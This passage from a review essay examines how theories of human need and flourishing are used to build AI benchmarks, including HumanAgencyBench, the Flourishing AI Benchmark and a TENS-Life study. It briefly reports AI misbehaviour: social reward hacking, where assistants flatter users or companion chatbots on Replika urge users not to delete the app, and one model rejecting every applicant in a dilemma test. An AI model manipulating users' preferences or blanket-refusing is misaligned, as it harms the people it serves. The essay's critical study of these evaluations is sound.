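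The researchers wrote five examples for each group and had GPT-4o-mini expand them to 100. They also made versions that state the applicant's gender, race or religion, which brought the benchmark to 3,700 dilemmas. The table gives approvals per 100 stories when no identity was stated.

| Model | Existence | Relatedness | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 47 | 74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 89 | 53 | 63 |
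| Llama-4-Maverick | 83 | 11 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83 | 91 | 96 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 41 | 11 | 43 |
| Claude-3.7-sonnet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four of the six models approved clearly more growth stories than relatedness stories, which doesn't fit the order existence, relatedness, growth. Myung and colleagues describe Llama-3.1-8B as reversing that order, but the apparent reversal is mostly due to missing answers. The model gave no decision on 13 existence stories, and in every group it approved over 90% of the stories it did decide on.

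In another version, the model saw three applicants, one from each group, and had to admit exactly one. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen3-14B and Claude-3.7-sonnet mostly chose the existence applicant, while the other three models spread their choices more evenly. Claude had rejected everyone when it judged applicants one at a time, so those rejections reflected how it treated the rules, not how it ranks needs. Stating an applicant's identity also changed some decisions. For example, Llama-4-Maverick approved fewer applicants in all three groups when the story said they were Black, Asian or Hindu.

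It is hard to say what a good result would be. Myung and colleagues treat a preference for existence as closer to human priorities, but they didn't give the dilemmas to people, and they leave the study of human priorities to future research. They also read Alderfer's groups as a ranking, although he had loosened the order. Even Maslow's order would be the wrong kind of evidence here, because it describes which of her own needs one person will want to meet, whereas the inspector has to decide which of several strangers has the strongest claim. The good reasons to admit the starving applicant come from arguments about urgency like Scanlon's.

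The stories also differ because the programmer offers skills the country could use and the man looking for his mentor doesn't. A model that approves the programmer may do so for the country's benefit rather than because it ranks growth above relationships. The instructions also limit exceptions to a very small number, but the model is given each case separately and can't keep count.

A version without these flaws would still test how a model allocates something scarce among strangers. The student with the essay needs the assistant to notice that she is exhausted and give her a reply that helps, and she isn't competing with anyone for its attention. A model could send every starving applicant through the gate and still write her essay without asking her a question.

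### Using the hierarchy only as a set of labels

Researchers still build tests on Maslow's hierarchy, although its order has little support. Chung and colleagues use Maslow's and Reiss's lists as "operational taxonomies", or sets of labels for sorting behaviour, and don't assume that people must meet their needs in a strict sequence. Their paper elsewhere calls Maslow's hierarchy a "theory of need priority", but the order doesn't affect the scoring, since a model gets the same credit for recognising safety as for recognising esteem. The evidence against the hierarchy therefore doesn't undermine their results.

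The defence is weaker when an evaluator uses the labels to score how an assistant treats people, because the choice of labels then affects the score. If Maslow's five levels were weighted equally, physiological needs and safety would together make up two-fifths of the marks. Alderfer's scheme puts them in one group of three, so they would make up a third. Reiss's sixteen desires would give eating and vengeance a sixteenth each, so an assistant could earn marks by helping someone take revenge on a former partner. Maslow saw part of this problem. He thought that lists of drives "will get us nowhere" and that a list of physiological needs could be almost any length, depending on how specific it was.

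A label can also leave out an important qualification. Maslow says that healthy self-esteem rests on real capacity and achievement and on respect from others, so false praise doesn't meet the need he had in mind. A judge who knew only the word "esteem" might give full marks to an assistant that called the student's weak draft brilliant. Adding the qualification to the rubric is an easy fix, but someone has to find it in the theory first.

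Omissions are harder to notice. Maslow's five basic needs do not include honesty, fairness or the freedom to speak, seek information and do as one wishes without harming others, because he treats these as preconditions for meeting the needs. He mentions independence under esteem. Chung and colleagues do too, but they put it under self-actualization when they sort Reiss's desires into Maslow's levels. This hardly matters in a test of motive recognition, but it could leave a rubric for assistants with no criterion that covers what critics of paternalism fear most, an assistant that quietly steers a user towards the choice it rates best for her.

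Chung and colleagues considered self-determination theory, which includes autonomy among its three central needs, but decided that these needs were too few and too abstract for labelling everyday stories. That reason is sensible when the task is to tell many motives apart, but much weaker when an evaluator wants to know whether an assistant left the decision to the user.

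## Self-determination theory and its three needs

The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have worked on self-determination theory since about 1980. The theory began with research on why people do some things purely for their own sake, and grew into an account of what everyone needs for psychological health. It lists only three needs: autonomy, competence and relatedness. AI researchers have used these needs to score assistants and to argue about what relationships people should have with assistants.

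### What the needs are

Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, define a psychological need as something innate that people must have to grow and be well. They compare it to a plant's need for water, which we know about because plants flourish with water and wither without it. To show that people need something, a psychologist would likewise have to find that they do well in conditions that satisfy the need and badly in conditions that thwart it, whether or not they value it. This definition is much closer than Maslow's ranking of wants to the idea that a need is something whose absence causes serious harm. Deci and Ryan add that psychological health requires satisfying all three needs.

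Vansteenkiste, Ryan and Soenens (2020), in *Basic psychological need theory*, describe each need by how its satisfaction and its frustration feel:

- Autonomy is the sense of acting willingly, so that a person's actions, thoughts and feelings seem her own. If something frustrates it, she feels pressured or torn.
- Competence is the sense of being effective and of using and extending one's skills. Its frustration feels like failure or helplessness.
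- Relatedness is the sense of warmth, care and mattering to other people. Its frustration feels like exclusion or loneliness.

Self-determination theory distinguishes autonomy from independence. A person acts autonomously when she endorses what she is doing, however much help she gets. A student who asks her tutor for advice, agrees with it and follows it is acting autonomously. She is less autonomous if she writes the whole essay alone only because she would feel guilty otherwise. So an assistant can support autonomy while doing a lot for its user, as long as the help serves aims the user accepts.

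People seldom set out to satisfy these needs. Deci and Ryan describe a man who sits down at the piano in the evening and loses himself in the music. His pleasure depends on autonomy and competence, because he wouldn't enjoy playing if someone forced him to or if the piece were too hard for him, but he is only trying to play. They also contrast psychological needs with hunger, which occupies more of a person's thoughts the longer it lasts. Someone whose psychological needs go unmet is more likely than a hungry person to give up on satisfying them and settle for substitutes. This might have happened to the man who tells an assistant that he doesn't want company.

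### The test for a basic need

Vansteenkiste and colleagues set out nine criteria that any addition to the list would have to meet. Five are basic:

1. The need concerns psychological functioning, so food and sleep don't qualify.
2. Satisfying it contributes to well-being, and frustrating it predicts ill-being.
3. It is an evolved part of human nature.
4. It is distinct from the other needs and doesn't arise only when they are frustrated.
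5. It affects everyone's well-being, whatever their culture, personality or desire for it.

The other four follow from these. The need should affect many areas of life, appear in concrete experiences, lead people to seek out what satisfies it, and help explain why some environments are good for people and others bad.

Researchers used to treat low satisfaction of a need as evidence that the need was frustrated. They now measure satisfaction and frustration separately, because a need can go unsatisfied without anything thwarting it. An assistant that hands a student a finished essay may not help her feel competent, but one that ridicules her draft undermines her sense of competence. In 2011 studies of athletes, satisfaction and frustration were only moderately correlated, and frustration predicted problems such as burnout better than low satisfaction did. An evaluator who counted only supportive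 behaviour could therefore miss the harm done by an assistant that is warm in most replies but humiliates the user in one.

### The evidence on well-being

Much research links the three needs to well-being. Vansteenkiste and colleagues cite five meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) and conclude that the needs play a prominent role in development and wellness across cultures. Howard, Bradshaw and Ryan (2025) point to a later review of more than 60 meta-analyses relevant to the theory. Ryan co-wrote both articles, so they present the case as the theory's proponents see it.

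Much of this research is correlational. Satisfying a need may make people happier, but happier people may also find it easier to make friends and feel capable. The studies also typically use questionnaires to measure the needs, and often well-being too, as Tay and Diener's survey did, so a cheerful mood can raise both scores. Pooling hundreds of such studies gives a more precise estimate of the correlation but doesn't remove the bias they share.

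Experiments can help identify causes. Rewarding people for an activity they already enjoy can reduce their interest in it, which the theory explains as a loss of autonomy. In randomised studies in Korean secondary schools, training teachers to support their pupils' autonomy led to less bullying in their classes. These results show that supportive treatment has effects, though the training may have worked through something other than the three needs. The evidence is less clear from measures that don't depend on self-report. Howard and colleagues describe a study in which brain responses to feedback appeared to differ from what participants reported feeling.

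The claim that all three needs are necessary is harder to support, because a correlation only shows that people with more of something tend to do better. Necessary condition analysis checks whether people ever reach a high level of well-being without some minimum of it. In one such analysis of three samples of employees, Howard and colleagues found that autonomy was generally necessary for well-being at work, but relatedness was not consistently necessary. Another recent analysis found that employees needed all three to thrive. A defender of the theory could say that people who are lonely at work may have good friends elsewhere. Similarly, a user whose friends already meet her need for relatedness doesn't need a chatbot to meet it.

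### Whether three needs are enough

In 2001 Kennon Sheldon and colleagues compared ten candidate needs: the theory's three plus self-esteem, security, self-actualization, pleasure, physical thriving, popularity and money. According to Scientific American's *Dissecting Happiness*, one group of students described their most satisfying event of the past month, another their most satisfying event of the past week, and a third both their most and least satisfying events of the semester. Autonomy, competence, relatedness and self-esteem ranked highest. A lack of these four, and of security, featured prominently in the unsatisfying events.

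The comparison supports the theory's three needs but doesn't show that they are the only ones. Students described memorable moments in their lives, and someone who always has enough to eat is unlikely to mention food when recalling the best day of the term. Self-esteem is also a problem for the theory, since it did about as well as the three needs. Vansteenkiste and colleagues reply that self-esteem is not a distinct need, because people worry about their worth mainly when their other needs are frustrated and feel good about themselves when those needs are met.

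They make a similar argument about security, saying that people typically want it when others have controlled, neglected or overwhelmed them. This is less convincing, because security would also show up mainly in bad events if it mattered in its own right but people noticed it only when they lost it. A woman whose former partner is threatening her needs to be safe, and it would be strange for an assistant to treat her fear as a by-product of lost autonomy.

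Researchers have since proposed several other needs. Martela and Ryan (2015) investigated beneficence, the feeling of having a positive impact on others, because earlier research had found that people who strive to give to others tend to be happier. Beneficence predicted well-being over and above the three needs, which suggested that it might be a need too. But in a later study, the feeling of having a bad effect on others predicted no additional ill-being once Martela and Ryan had accounted for frustration of the three needs. They concluded that beneficence enhances well-being without being a basic need, which would make helping others an interest rather than a need.

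Novelty and morality are still candidates for addition to the three needs. In one set of studies, new and varied experiences improved well-being whether or not people liked novelty, but another team found some evidence that the benefit depends on how open a person is to new experiences. A third team found that feeling moral explained part of people's well-being that the three needs didn't. Vansteenkiste and colleagues want evidence that such effects last and hold for everyone before they add a need, and suggest that some candidates may turn out to be parts of existing needs. Howard and colleagues think it is still unclear whether novelty helps in general or only in certain settings.

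What the list leaves out matters more to an evaluator than how many needs it contains. Autonomy partly covers the student who thinks handing in someone else's essay is cheating, because she wouldn't fully endorse doing it. The theory doesn't cover her lack of sleep, because it deliberately leaves out physical needs. An assistant that helped her work happily through a fourth night without sleep could therefore get a perfect score under a standard built only on these three needs.

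### A needs questionnaire completed by a model

Designers can apply the theory to technology through METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), which comes with a set of questionnaires. One of them, TENS-Life, measures how a technology affects its users' needs in their lives. It gives separate scores from 1 to 7 for how much the technology supports each need and how much it frustrates that need.

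*All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) used TENS-Life without human respondents. GPT-4.1 played seven people who had learned that day that a close relative had dementia, and had no friends or family to support them. They differed in personality, coping style, resilience and how strongly they resisted being told what to do, except that two of the seven were copies of others with only the age or gender changed. Each talked to four assistants for up to ten turns a side, for 28 conversations in total. Another model, gpt-5.4, then read each transcript and filled in the questionnaire.

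The table shows support before each slash and frustration after it. Net support is the average difference between the two.

| Assistant | Autonomy | Competence | Relatedness | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.29 / 1.05 | 5.14 / 1.00 | 5.10 / 1.00 | 4.16 |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 4.90 / 1.29 | 5.86 / 1.10 | 5.05 / 1.00 | 4.14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.90 / 1.10 | 4.38 / 1.14 | 4.52 / 1.00 | 3.52 |
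| Mistral-Medium | 3.76 / 2.10 | 3.67 / 2.86 | 3.86 / 1.14 | 1.73 |

Mistral-Medium did worst on every measure. The gap between DeepSeek and Claude is far too small to be meaningful with seven simulated users. The frustration scores cluster at the bottom of the scale, which is known as a floor effect. The judge gave the lowest possible score for relatedness frustration in all 21 conversations with assistants other than Mistral-Medium. Fonseca and colleagues warn that this lack of variation doesn't indicate a precise measurement.

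The low scores are surprising because the same study found that all four assistants wrote 1.8 to 3.3 times as much as the person they were advising and tended to offer solutions before exploring the situation. These habits may not have made anyone feel excluded or incapable. But the simulated users may also have been too polite to complain, and a judge with only a transcript could easily mistake politeness for contentment.

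It is unclear what a self-report questionnaire measures when nobody reports on themselves. A caregiver's answers are evidence about her needs because she knows how the conversation made her feel. The judge doesn't have that knowledge, and this study had no real caregiver whose life the advice could affect. At best, the judge's scores estimate how a real person who had written those messages would have answered. Fonseca and colleagues accept that the scores are inferences from text and shouldn't be equated with measured human states.

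In practice, gpt-5.4 was using TENS-Life as a rubric. This is reasonable, but a rubric needs its own evidence that different judges apply it consistently and that its scores match what real users say. The study has neither kind of evidence for its needs scores, which came from a single judge made by the same company as one of the assistants. When four models rated the simulated users' characteristics earlier in the study, the reliability of a single judge was 0.87 for broad personality traits, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.53 for confidence in one's ability to cope. Feeling competent seems more like confidence in coping than like a personality trait, which gives some reason for caution about the needs scores. Fonseca and colleagues recommend a panel of judges for such inner appraisals.

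### Turning autonomy into observable behaviour

An evaluator can score what the assistant does instead of guessing how the user feels. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) test six behaviours that they think support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future through action. They derive the behaviours from philosophical and scientific theories of agency, but most are close to the need for autonomy. Encouraging learning is closer to competence, and maintaining social boundaries bears on relatedness.

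| Behaviour | What the simulated user writes | What the assistant should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | A request that lacks crucial information | Ask for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | A decision in which an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, competes with money | Help the user follow the odd value | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | A dense paragraph with one false claim | Correct it without being asked | 39.6% |
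| Defer Important Decisions | A plea to make a major life decision | Leave the decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | A study question, with a request for guidance but not the answer | Guide the user's thinking | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | A proposal that the assistant become, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | Decline and explain its limits | 33.0% |

GPT-4.1 wrote and filtered the messages, 500 for each behaviour, and 25 models replied to them. Another model, o3, scored each reply by starting at ten points and subtracting some for each listed fault. In one test, a statistics student wanted help working out why a measure of fit kept falling as she added variables to her model. A reply that suggested an experiment and asked her guiding questions kept all ten points. A reply that explained the answer outright had four faults worth 18 points in total and scored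 zero.

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst on Avoid Value Manipulation, scoring 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Newer models did better on some measures and worse on others. Four of the latest scored between 62% and 81% on asking clarifying questions, which many older models almost never did. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7% on social boundaries, down from around 90% for Anthropic's earlier Claude 3.5 models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current assistants.

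Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the o3 judge's ratings scored 0.58 against the average human rating, while individual people's ratings scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. The judge matches general opinion better than one person does, but people disagree considerably about what supports agency. The tests are in English and last only one turn. Sturgeon and colleagues present them as a diagnostic tool and don't want developers to train models to maximise the scores.

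Defer Important Decisions shows that a test of autonomy can easily become a test of independence. In the typical reply, the assistant hesitated and then recommended a course of action. But on Deci and Ryan's account, a user acts autonomously if she asks for a recommendation, thinks about it and agrees with it. The simulated users do say they will act on whatever the assistant replies, and Sturgeon and colleagues worry that in such a brief exchange the user would stop being the real source of her own decision. Their worry seems right for someone who promises to quit her job if the assistant tells her to. For ordinary advice, a better criterion might be whether the reply gives the user the reasons and alternatives she needs to accept or reject the recommendation for herself.

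### Relationships that change what people want

A single-message test can't detect an assistant that gradually changes its user's wishes over months. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025), Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues argue that this will matter more as assistants remember their users and do more on their behalf. People respond socially even to simple programs. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, recalled that his secretary knew it was a program but still asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

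Feeling close to an assistant can change what a user wants and how she rates its replies. The assistant can then get high ratings by changing her instead of helping her. Kirk and colleagues call this social reward hacking. Their examples are flattery and companion chatbots on the app Replika that urged users not to delete the app. They use the term "socioaffective alignment" for aligning an assistant with its user's goals while taking account of how the two influence each other. They propose asking whether the relationship supports or undermines the user's autonomy, competence and relatedness. These needs have an advantage as a standard because, if the theory is right, they stay the same even when the assistant has changed the user's preferences.

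Kirk and colleagues connect competence with the conflict between a person's present and later wants. An assistant that immediately does everything for its user may give her a shallow sense of mastery while her own abilities decline. They suggest that it could add some friction, such as a step that discourages reliance, or use evidence and sound argument to help her change, if she seeks that. But they leave open how much her present wants should count against her future well-being, and the three needs don't provide an answer. Insisting on coaching the student tonight may build her competence but undermine her autonomy, while writing the essay respects her request but teaches her nothing. Requiring that she seek the help protects her autonomy, but it gives the assistant little guidance when she seeks a finished essay.

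The need for autonomy again raises the problem of telling legitimate changes in what people want from illegitimate ones, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left open. A personalised assistant could help someone make decisions by filtering an overwhelming amount of information, but people are also more willing to take advice from those they feel close to. Kirk and colleagues don't solve the problem either, but they call for studies of people using assistants in their everyday lives.

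Self-determination theory has a difficulty with relatedness because it describes needs in terms of experiences. An assistant could in principle satisfy the need by making a lonely man feel cared for, much as Nozick's machine could give him the experience of having friends. Kirk and colleagues accept that AI companions can ease loneliness and may meet the need in some ways. They also worry that users will withdraw from other people or become less able to handle compromise and conflict, and they speak of a need for authentic human connection, which requires more than feeling connected. An evaluator who asked the man only how connected he felt could still give a high score to an assistant that had replaced his last friend.

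## Measures of flourishing

Self-determination theory covers only psychological needs, so an evaluator who relied on it would need other standards for health and money. Measures of flourishing aim to cover a person's whole life. AI researchers have mainly built on a measure by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard. He defines flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good".

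### VanderWeele's domains

In his 2017 paper *On the Promotion of Human Flourishing*, VanderWeele proposed five domains, on which people rate their own lives:

- happiness and life satisfaction
- mental and physical health
- meaning and purpose, including whether the things they do seem worthwhile
- character and virtue, including whether they act to promote good and can give up some happiness now for more later
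- close social relationships, including whether these are as satisfying as they would like

According to *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh et al., 2025), Tyler VanderWeele chose domains for his flourishing measure that nearly everyone wants and that people want for their own sake. People don't want money for its own sake, but it is hard to go on flourishing without it. A longer version of the measure, Secure Flourish, therefore adds financial and material stability, with questions about how much people worry about monthly expenses, food, housing and safety.

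A list of needs implies a threshold below which a person suffers serious harm. VanderWeele's measure has no such threshold and covers much more than the avoidance of serious harm. A retired engineer with a good pension, sound health and several friends might meet a needs-based standard, but if he found his days pointless, he would score low on meaning. But the measure doesn't indicate urgency. Finding him a hobby could raise his score by as much as finding a homeless woman a bed would raise hers. An evaluator who agreed with Scanlon that the bed matters more would have to add a rule giving it priority.

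Choosing the domains also means taking a position in earlier disputes. Because character is a domain, Feinberg's greedy and contented man lacks part of a good life, though Feinberg considered him well off. Autonomy is not a domain, so an assistant that made all of someone's decisions for her, and made them well, could in principle raise every score.

### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

Hilliard and colleagues turned these six domains into a test of AI models and added a seventh, faith and spirituality. Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, directed the research.

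The test has 1,229 questions. About 69% have a single correct answer, and most of those come from existing exams and benchmarks. For example, a model earns credit for Meaning by correctly stating what Kant thought morality requires, and for Health by naming the hormone that may link obesity to endometrial cancer. The other questions are open-ended, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Language models drafted many of these open-ended questions.

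LLM judges score the open-ended replies. For each dimension, a judge plays an expert in the field, such as a financial professional for Finances, and decides whether the reply is relevant to that dimension. If it is, the judge answers 25 weighted yes-or-no questions. For example, a reply gains one point for considering long-term effects and two for exceptional compassion. It loses three for refusing without a reason and 100 for promoting harmful behaviour. Hilliard and colleagues then convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100, counting any negative total as zero.

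Suppose a user asks how to allocate her retirement savings, and the model suggests discussing it with her family. The Finances judge scores the reply, and the Relationships judge also gives it a "tangential" score. Hilliard and colleagues combine each dimension's factual, open-ended and tangential scores using a geometric mean, a kind of average that one low score pulls down sharply. They then combine the results for the seven dimensions in the same way.

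Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models, once each. OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100, and the average was 60. No model reached their target of 90, which they call somewhat arbitrary. The table shows average scores across all the models, with o3's results in the last column.

| Dimension | Factual | Open-ended | Tangential | Combined | o3 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | 90 | 79 | 77 | 81 | 88 |
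| Health | 60 | 86 | 76 | 72 | 83 |
| Relationships | 51 | 83 | 73 | 67 | 79 |
| Happiness | 88 | 54 | 58 | 65 | 68 |
| Character | 32 | 87 | 84 | 58 | 87 |
| Meaning | 49 | 58 | 62 | 56 | 66 |
| Faith | 53 | 39 | 21 | 35 | 43 |

The combined scores hide large differences between their parts. Models gave good advice about character but did badly on multiple-choice questions about which of two actions was wrong. Eleven of the 28 models scored below 25% on these questions, which is worse than random guessing among four options. GPT-4o mini got 6% of them right but scored 85 on the open-ended questions. The multiple-choice format is a more likely explanation than poor moral judgment.

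The open-ended scores depend heavily on the judge. About 40% of the available points are for referring to or fitting the "principles" of a dimension, which the scoring questions don't spell out. Hilliard and colleagues have not yet compared the judges' scores with those of human experts. They also acknowledge that only a long-term study could show whether a model's advice helps people flourish.

A panel of specialists later reviewed the questions and found that too many were factual, especially for Faith and Character. In response, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues cut the set to 807 questions, 57% of them open-ended (*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, 2026). The 20 models they tested in December 2025 averaged 78, and xAI's Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 tied for first with 85. The average for Faith rose from 35 to 79.

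Much of this rise probably comes from changes to the test. Five models, including o3, appear in both sets of results, and each scored 12 to 15 points higher the second time. So a score of 80 on the new version can't be compared with a score of 70 on the old one.

### How faith became a dimension

VanderWeele regards religious community as a pathway to flourishing, like family, work and education, rather than a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues report his view but include faith anyway. They cite research by the Barna Group, an organisation that studies faith and culture, which found that people with a grounding in faith and ties to an active church tend to flourish more in many parts of life.

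That finding fits VanderWeele's view better than Hilliard and colleagues'. If churchgoing makes people happier and healthier, it is a means to happiness and health, which the benchmark already scores. Making religion a dimension because it has these effects would mean adding family, work and education too. Hilliard and colleagues could reply that financial stability is also a means and is still on the list. But almost everyone needs some money, while many people live well without religion.

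They also argue, more convincingly, that many religious people regard communion with God as central to flourishing. For those people faith is an end in itself, so it meets VanderWeele's second condition. It still fails the first, because many other people don't want it. An evaluator could allow for both groups by scoring faith only when a user has shown that it matters to her. The benchmark counts it towards every model's total, whether or not the user has shown this. Without Faith, o3's overall score would be about 78 instead of 72.

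### Scores under a Christian rubric

Skytland and colleagues also scored the 20 models under an explicitly Christian rubric. They kept the 807 questions and the method of calculation but changed the judges' roles and definitions. Each judge played a Christian expert in its dimension. The rubric drew on the Nicene Creed, a statement of belief that Catholic, Orthodox and Protestant churches share.

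| Dimension | General rubric | Christian rubric | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 80 | 75 | −5 |
| Character | 66 | 56 | −10 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 | −11 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 | −16 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 | −19 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 | −21 |
| Faith | 79 | 48 | −31 |

The overall average fell from 78 to 61, and every model lost between 10 and 22 points. The two Grok models dropped to 63, and Alibaba's Qwen3 took first place with 70.

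In one example, a user who hadn't mentioned religion was struggling to forgive a close friend. A typical reply suggested journalling, therapy and time, and said that letting go of resentment often helps the person who forgives. It scored higher under the general rubric than under the Christian one, whose judge objected that it treated forgiveness as a way of coping and didn't mention Scripture. A reply that cited the Bible and recommended prayer and perhaps a pastor scored high. Skytland and colleagues say elsewhere that a reply can score highly without citing the Bible, which is hard to reconcile with the judge's objection about Scripture.

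The paper argues that no assistant is neutral and that today's models default to "Procedural Secularism", meaning that they avoid claims about God, put individual autonomy first and use the language of therapy and consensus. Its main concern is the cumulative effect on people who repeatedly ask for guidance, which it compares to religious instruction. The paper doesn't claim that its standard applies to everyone, and it invites other traditions to build their own versions.

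The results show that a rubric's worldview affects its scores. The two rubrics use the same seven headings and give nearly the same scores for Health, but their scores differ by about 20 points on Happiness and Meaning. Gabriel's claim that people disagree little about the core of well-being therefore looks more plausible for health than for happiness.

It is less clear that the models favour a secular worldview. If a judge rewards Christian framing and models don't offer it unprompted, scores will fall. They might fall just as far under a Buddhist rubric, but Skytland and colleagues didn't test one. They also didn't test models instructed to answer as a Christian would, although they note that models can write in religious terms on request. The gap might be much smaller for a believer who mentions her faith. If she doesn't, the assistant could ask what matters to her instead of guessing.

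An obvious objection to both versions is that the sponsors set the standard. The Christian version's four main authors all work at Gloo, and contributors came from Biblica (a Bible ministry) and the WinShape Foundation (a Christian charity). The full set of questions and the models' replies are not public, so outsiders can't easily check how the judges applied the rubric. Skytland and colleagues can answer that every benchmark reflects somebody's values and that they state theirs openly. This is a good defence of a tool that helps Christians choose an assistant, but a weaker one of the general version, which claims to accommodate many worldviews but has a dimension that its sponsor helped to add.

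### Return on Flourishing

In *Optimising for Flourishing*, Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), two of whom work at VanderWeele's programme, replace faith with the broader "spiritual well-being". This includes meaning, hope and connection to something larger than oneself, and religious practice counts as one route to it. More people could accept that definition, but using the share of people who practise mindfulness as an indicator still favours some traditions. The other dimensions are physical, emotional, financial, relational and planetary well-being, and character no longer has its own dimension.

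They also want to measure what AI does to people's lives, which the benchmark doesn't attempt. They propose a ratio called Return on Flourishing:

$$RoF = \frac{\Delta F}{C}$$

Here F is a weighted sum of the six dimensions, ΔF is the change in F, and C is the resources used. ΔF should be measured relative to what would have happened without the system. The data for F would come from surveys and records such as sickness absence.

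In a hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers report less autonomy, less financial security and less meaning in their work. Ruan and colleagues would require the company to redesign the system, although an ordinary business case might count it as a success. Under their standard, every important dimension must stay above an agreed threshold and no affected group may suffer unacceptable losses, however large the total gain.

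These thresholds work partly like a list of needs, since gains elsewhere can't make up for falling below them. But Ruan and colleagues leave it to the people affected and later research to set the threshold levels and the weights in F. They suggest building F into the objectives of AI systems, but warn that Return on Flourishing isn't ready to serve as a reward function. The warning is sensible, because a system could raise F by changing how people answer the surveys without improving their lives, which resembles the social reward hacking that Kirk and colleagues describe.

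### The case for promoting flourishing

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should try to promote flourishing as well as prevent harm. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare work on AI safety to psychology in the decades when psychologists mostly studied mental illness, and so learned a lot about disorders but couldn't learn what a good life was.

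Laukkonen and colleagues say that safety rules create a "floor without ceiling", because an assistant can obey every rule and still flatter its users or give them quick answers instead of helping them understand. The rules also contain values that developers rarely acknowledge. Few people object when an assistant refuses to help build a bomb, but it may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, even though many people consider that wrong. Listing every harm in advance also becomes harder as AI systems do more. They suggest that a model trained towards good conduct might avoid many harms that nobody had thought to prohibit.

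That last suggestion is a hypothesis. They support it with evidence that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms, but language models may not respond to training as people respond to therapy. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which approving replies made people less willing to repair a relationship, give better support to the point about flattery. Even so, a developer could add flattery to the list of harms. The line between preventing harm and promoting good depends partly on what the evaluator treats as normal.

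Laukkonen and colleagues see the danger of paternalism. They ask who should specify the values, how users can meaningfully consent, and when an assistant may, for a user's long-term good, resist what she wants. They also ask how to train for flourishing without producing "manipulation, flattery, or homogenized moralizing".

The Flourishing AI Benchmark could encourage assistants to moralise. Its rubric gives a reply points for being persuasive, for exhorting the reader in line with clear values and for strongly encouraging her to act on the dimension being tested. It gives a point for prompting introspection but none for leaving the decision to her. An assistant trained to maximise that score could give the same moral advice to people with very different lives.

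Laukkonen and colleagues propose spreading the authority to define flourishing. Users would decide which goals an assistant should help them pursue, communities would adapt shared models to their own values, and many institutions would oversee the results. They contrast this with China, where the law requires AI systems to reflect core socialist values. They admit that any choice of direction reflects some culture's viewpoint and that many people will find it unhelpful or even harmful.

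Giving communities authority may not settle whose wishes take priority. If a church sets up an assistant for its members, a teenager who doubts her parents' faith may want different help from what the church intends. Individual choice works better for people who know what they want to change, such as a student who picks an assistant that makes her write her own essays. But the man who says he wants no company is unlikely to pick an assistant that would encourage him to look for friends.

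## Social theories of need and lists of capabilities

Psychological theories of need and measures of flourishing mostly concern how people feel or how they rate their lives. Economists and political philosophers have also asked what people must have, and what their society must provide, for them to live decently. An evaluator can draw on three of their theories, each with its own argument for which needs or capabilities to list.

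### Max-Neef's needs and satisfiers

The Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef published his theory of human needs in 1986 with the sociologist Antonio Elizalde and the philosopher Martin Hopenhayn. They wanted an alternative to economic growth as the measure of development in Latin America. They argued that development is about people rather than the objects measured by growth, so the best development is whatever most improves people's quality of life. Quality of life depends on the chances people have to satisfy their fundamental needs. They list nine of these needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. Only subsistence takes priority over the others.

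Max-Neef's Human Scale Development distinguishes needs from satisfiers, which Cameron (2023), in *Manfred Max Neef’s Human Scale Development and Geoethics*, describes as the basis of the approach. Food and shelter are satisfiers of the need for subsistence, and study is a satisfier of the need for understanding. One satisfier can serve several needs. For example, breastfeeding gives a baby food, protection, affection and a sense of identity. On this view, all cultures have the same needs but differ in how they satisfy them.

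The evidence for that claim is thin. Max-Neef and his colleagues admit that they can't be certain the needs are constant, and they appeal largely to common sense. They call their list provisional, and they leave out transcendence because they don't yet consider it universal. The separation also makes the claim hard to refute, because if a society seems to lack a need, a defender can reply that it satisfies the need in an unfamiliar way. Their conditions for a good list are mainly practical: people should recognise the needs as their own, and the list should be short but leave out no fundamental need.

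They also designed a workshop in which people receive a grid with the theorists' list of needs and fill in whatever prevents their society from meeting each one. In Bogotá in 1987, fifty Colombian academics and university officials chose entries such as aggressiveness, censorship, obedience and apathy, and concluded that the problem underlying the country's violence was fear.

### A companion chatbot as a satisfier

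Max-Neef sorts satisfiers into five classes, including one that only seems to meet a need and one that makes the need harder to meet. Suppose a lonely man talks to a companion chatbot every evening to satisfy his need for affection. The table shows what evidence would place the chatbot in each class.

| Class | What it does | Evidence about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyer | Makes the need harder to satisfy over time and damages other needs | After a year he is lonelier than he would have been without it, and has dropped out of the clubs he belonged to |
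| Pseudo-satisfier | Gives a false sense that the need is met | He feels better after each chat, but is as lonely as ever the next day and has nobody to ring in a crisis |
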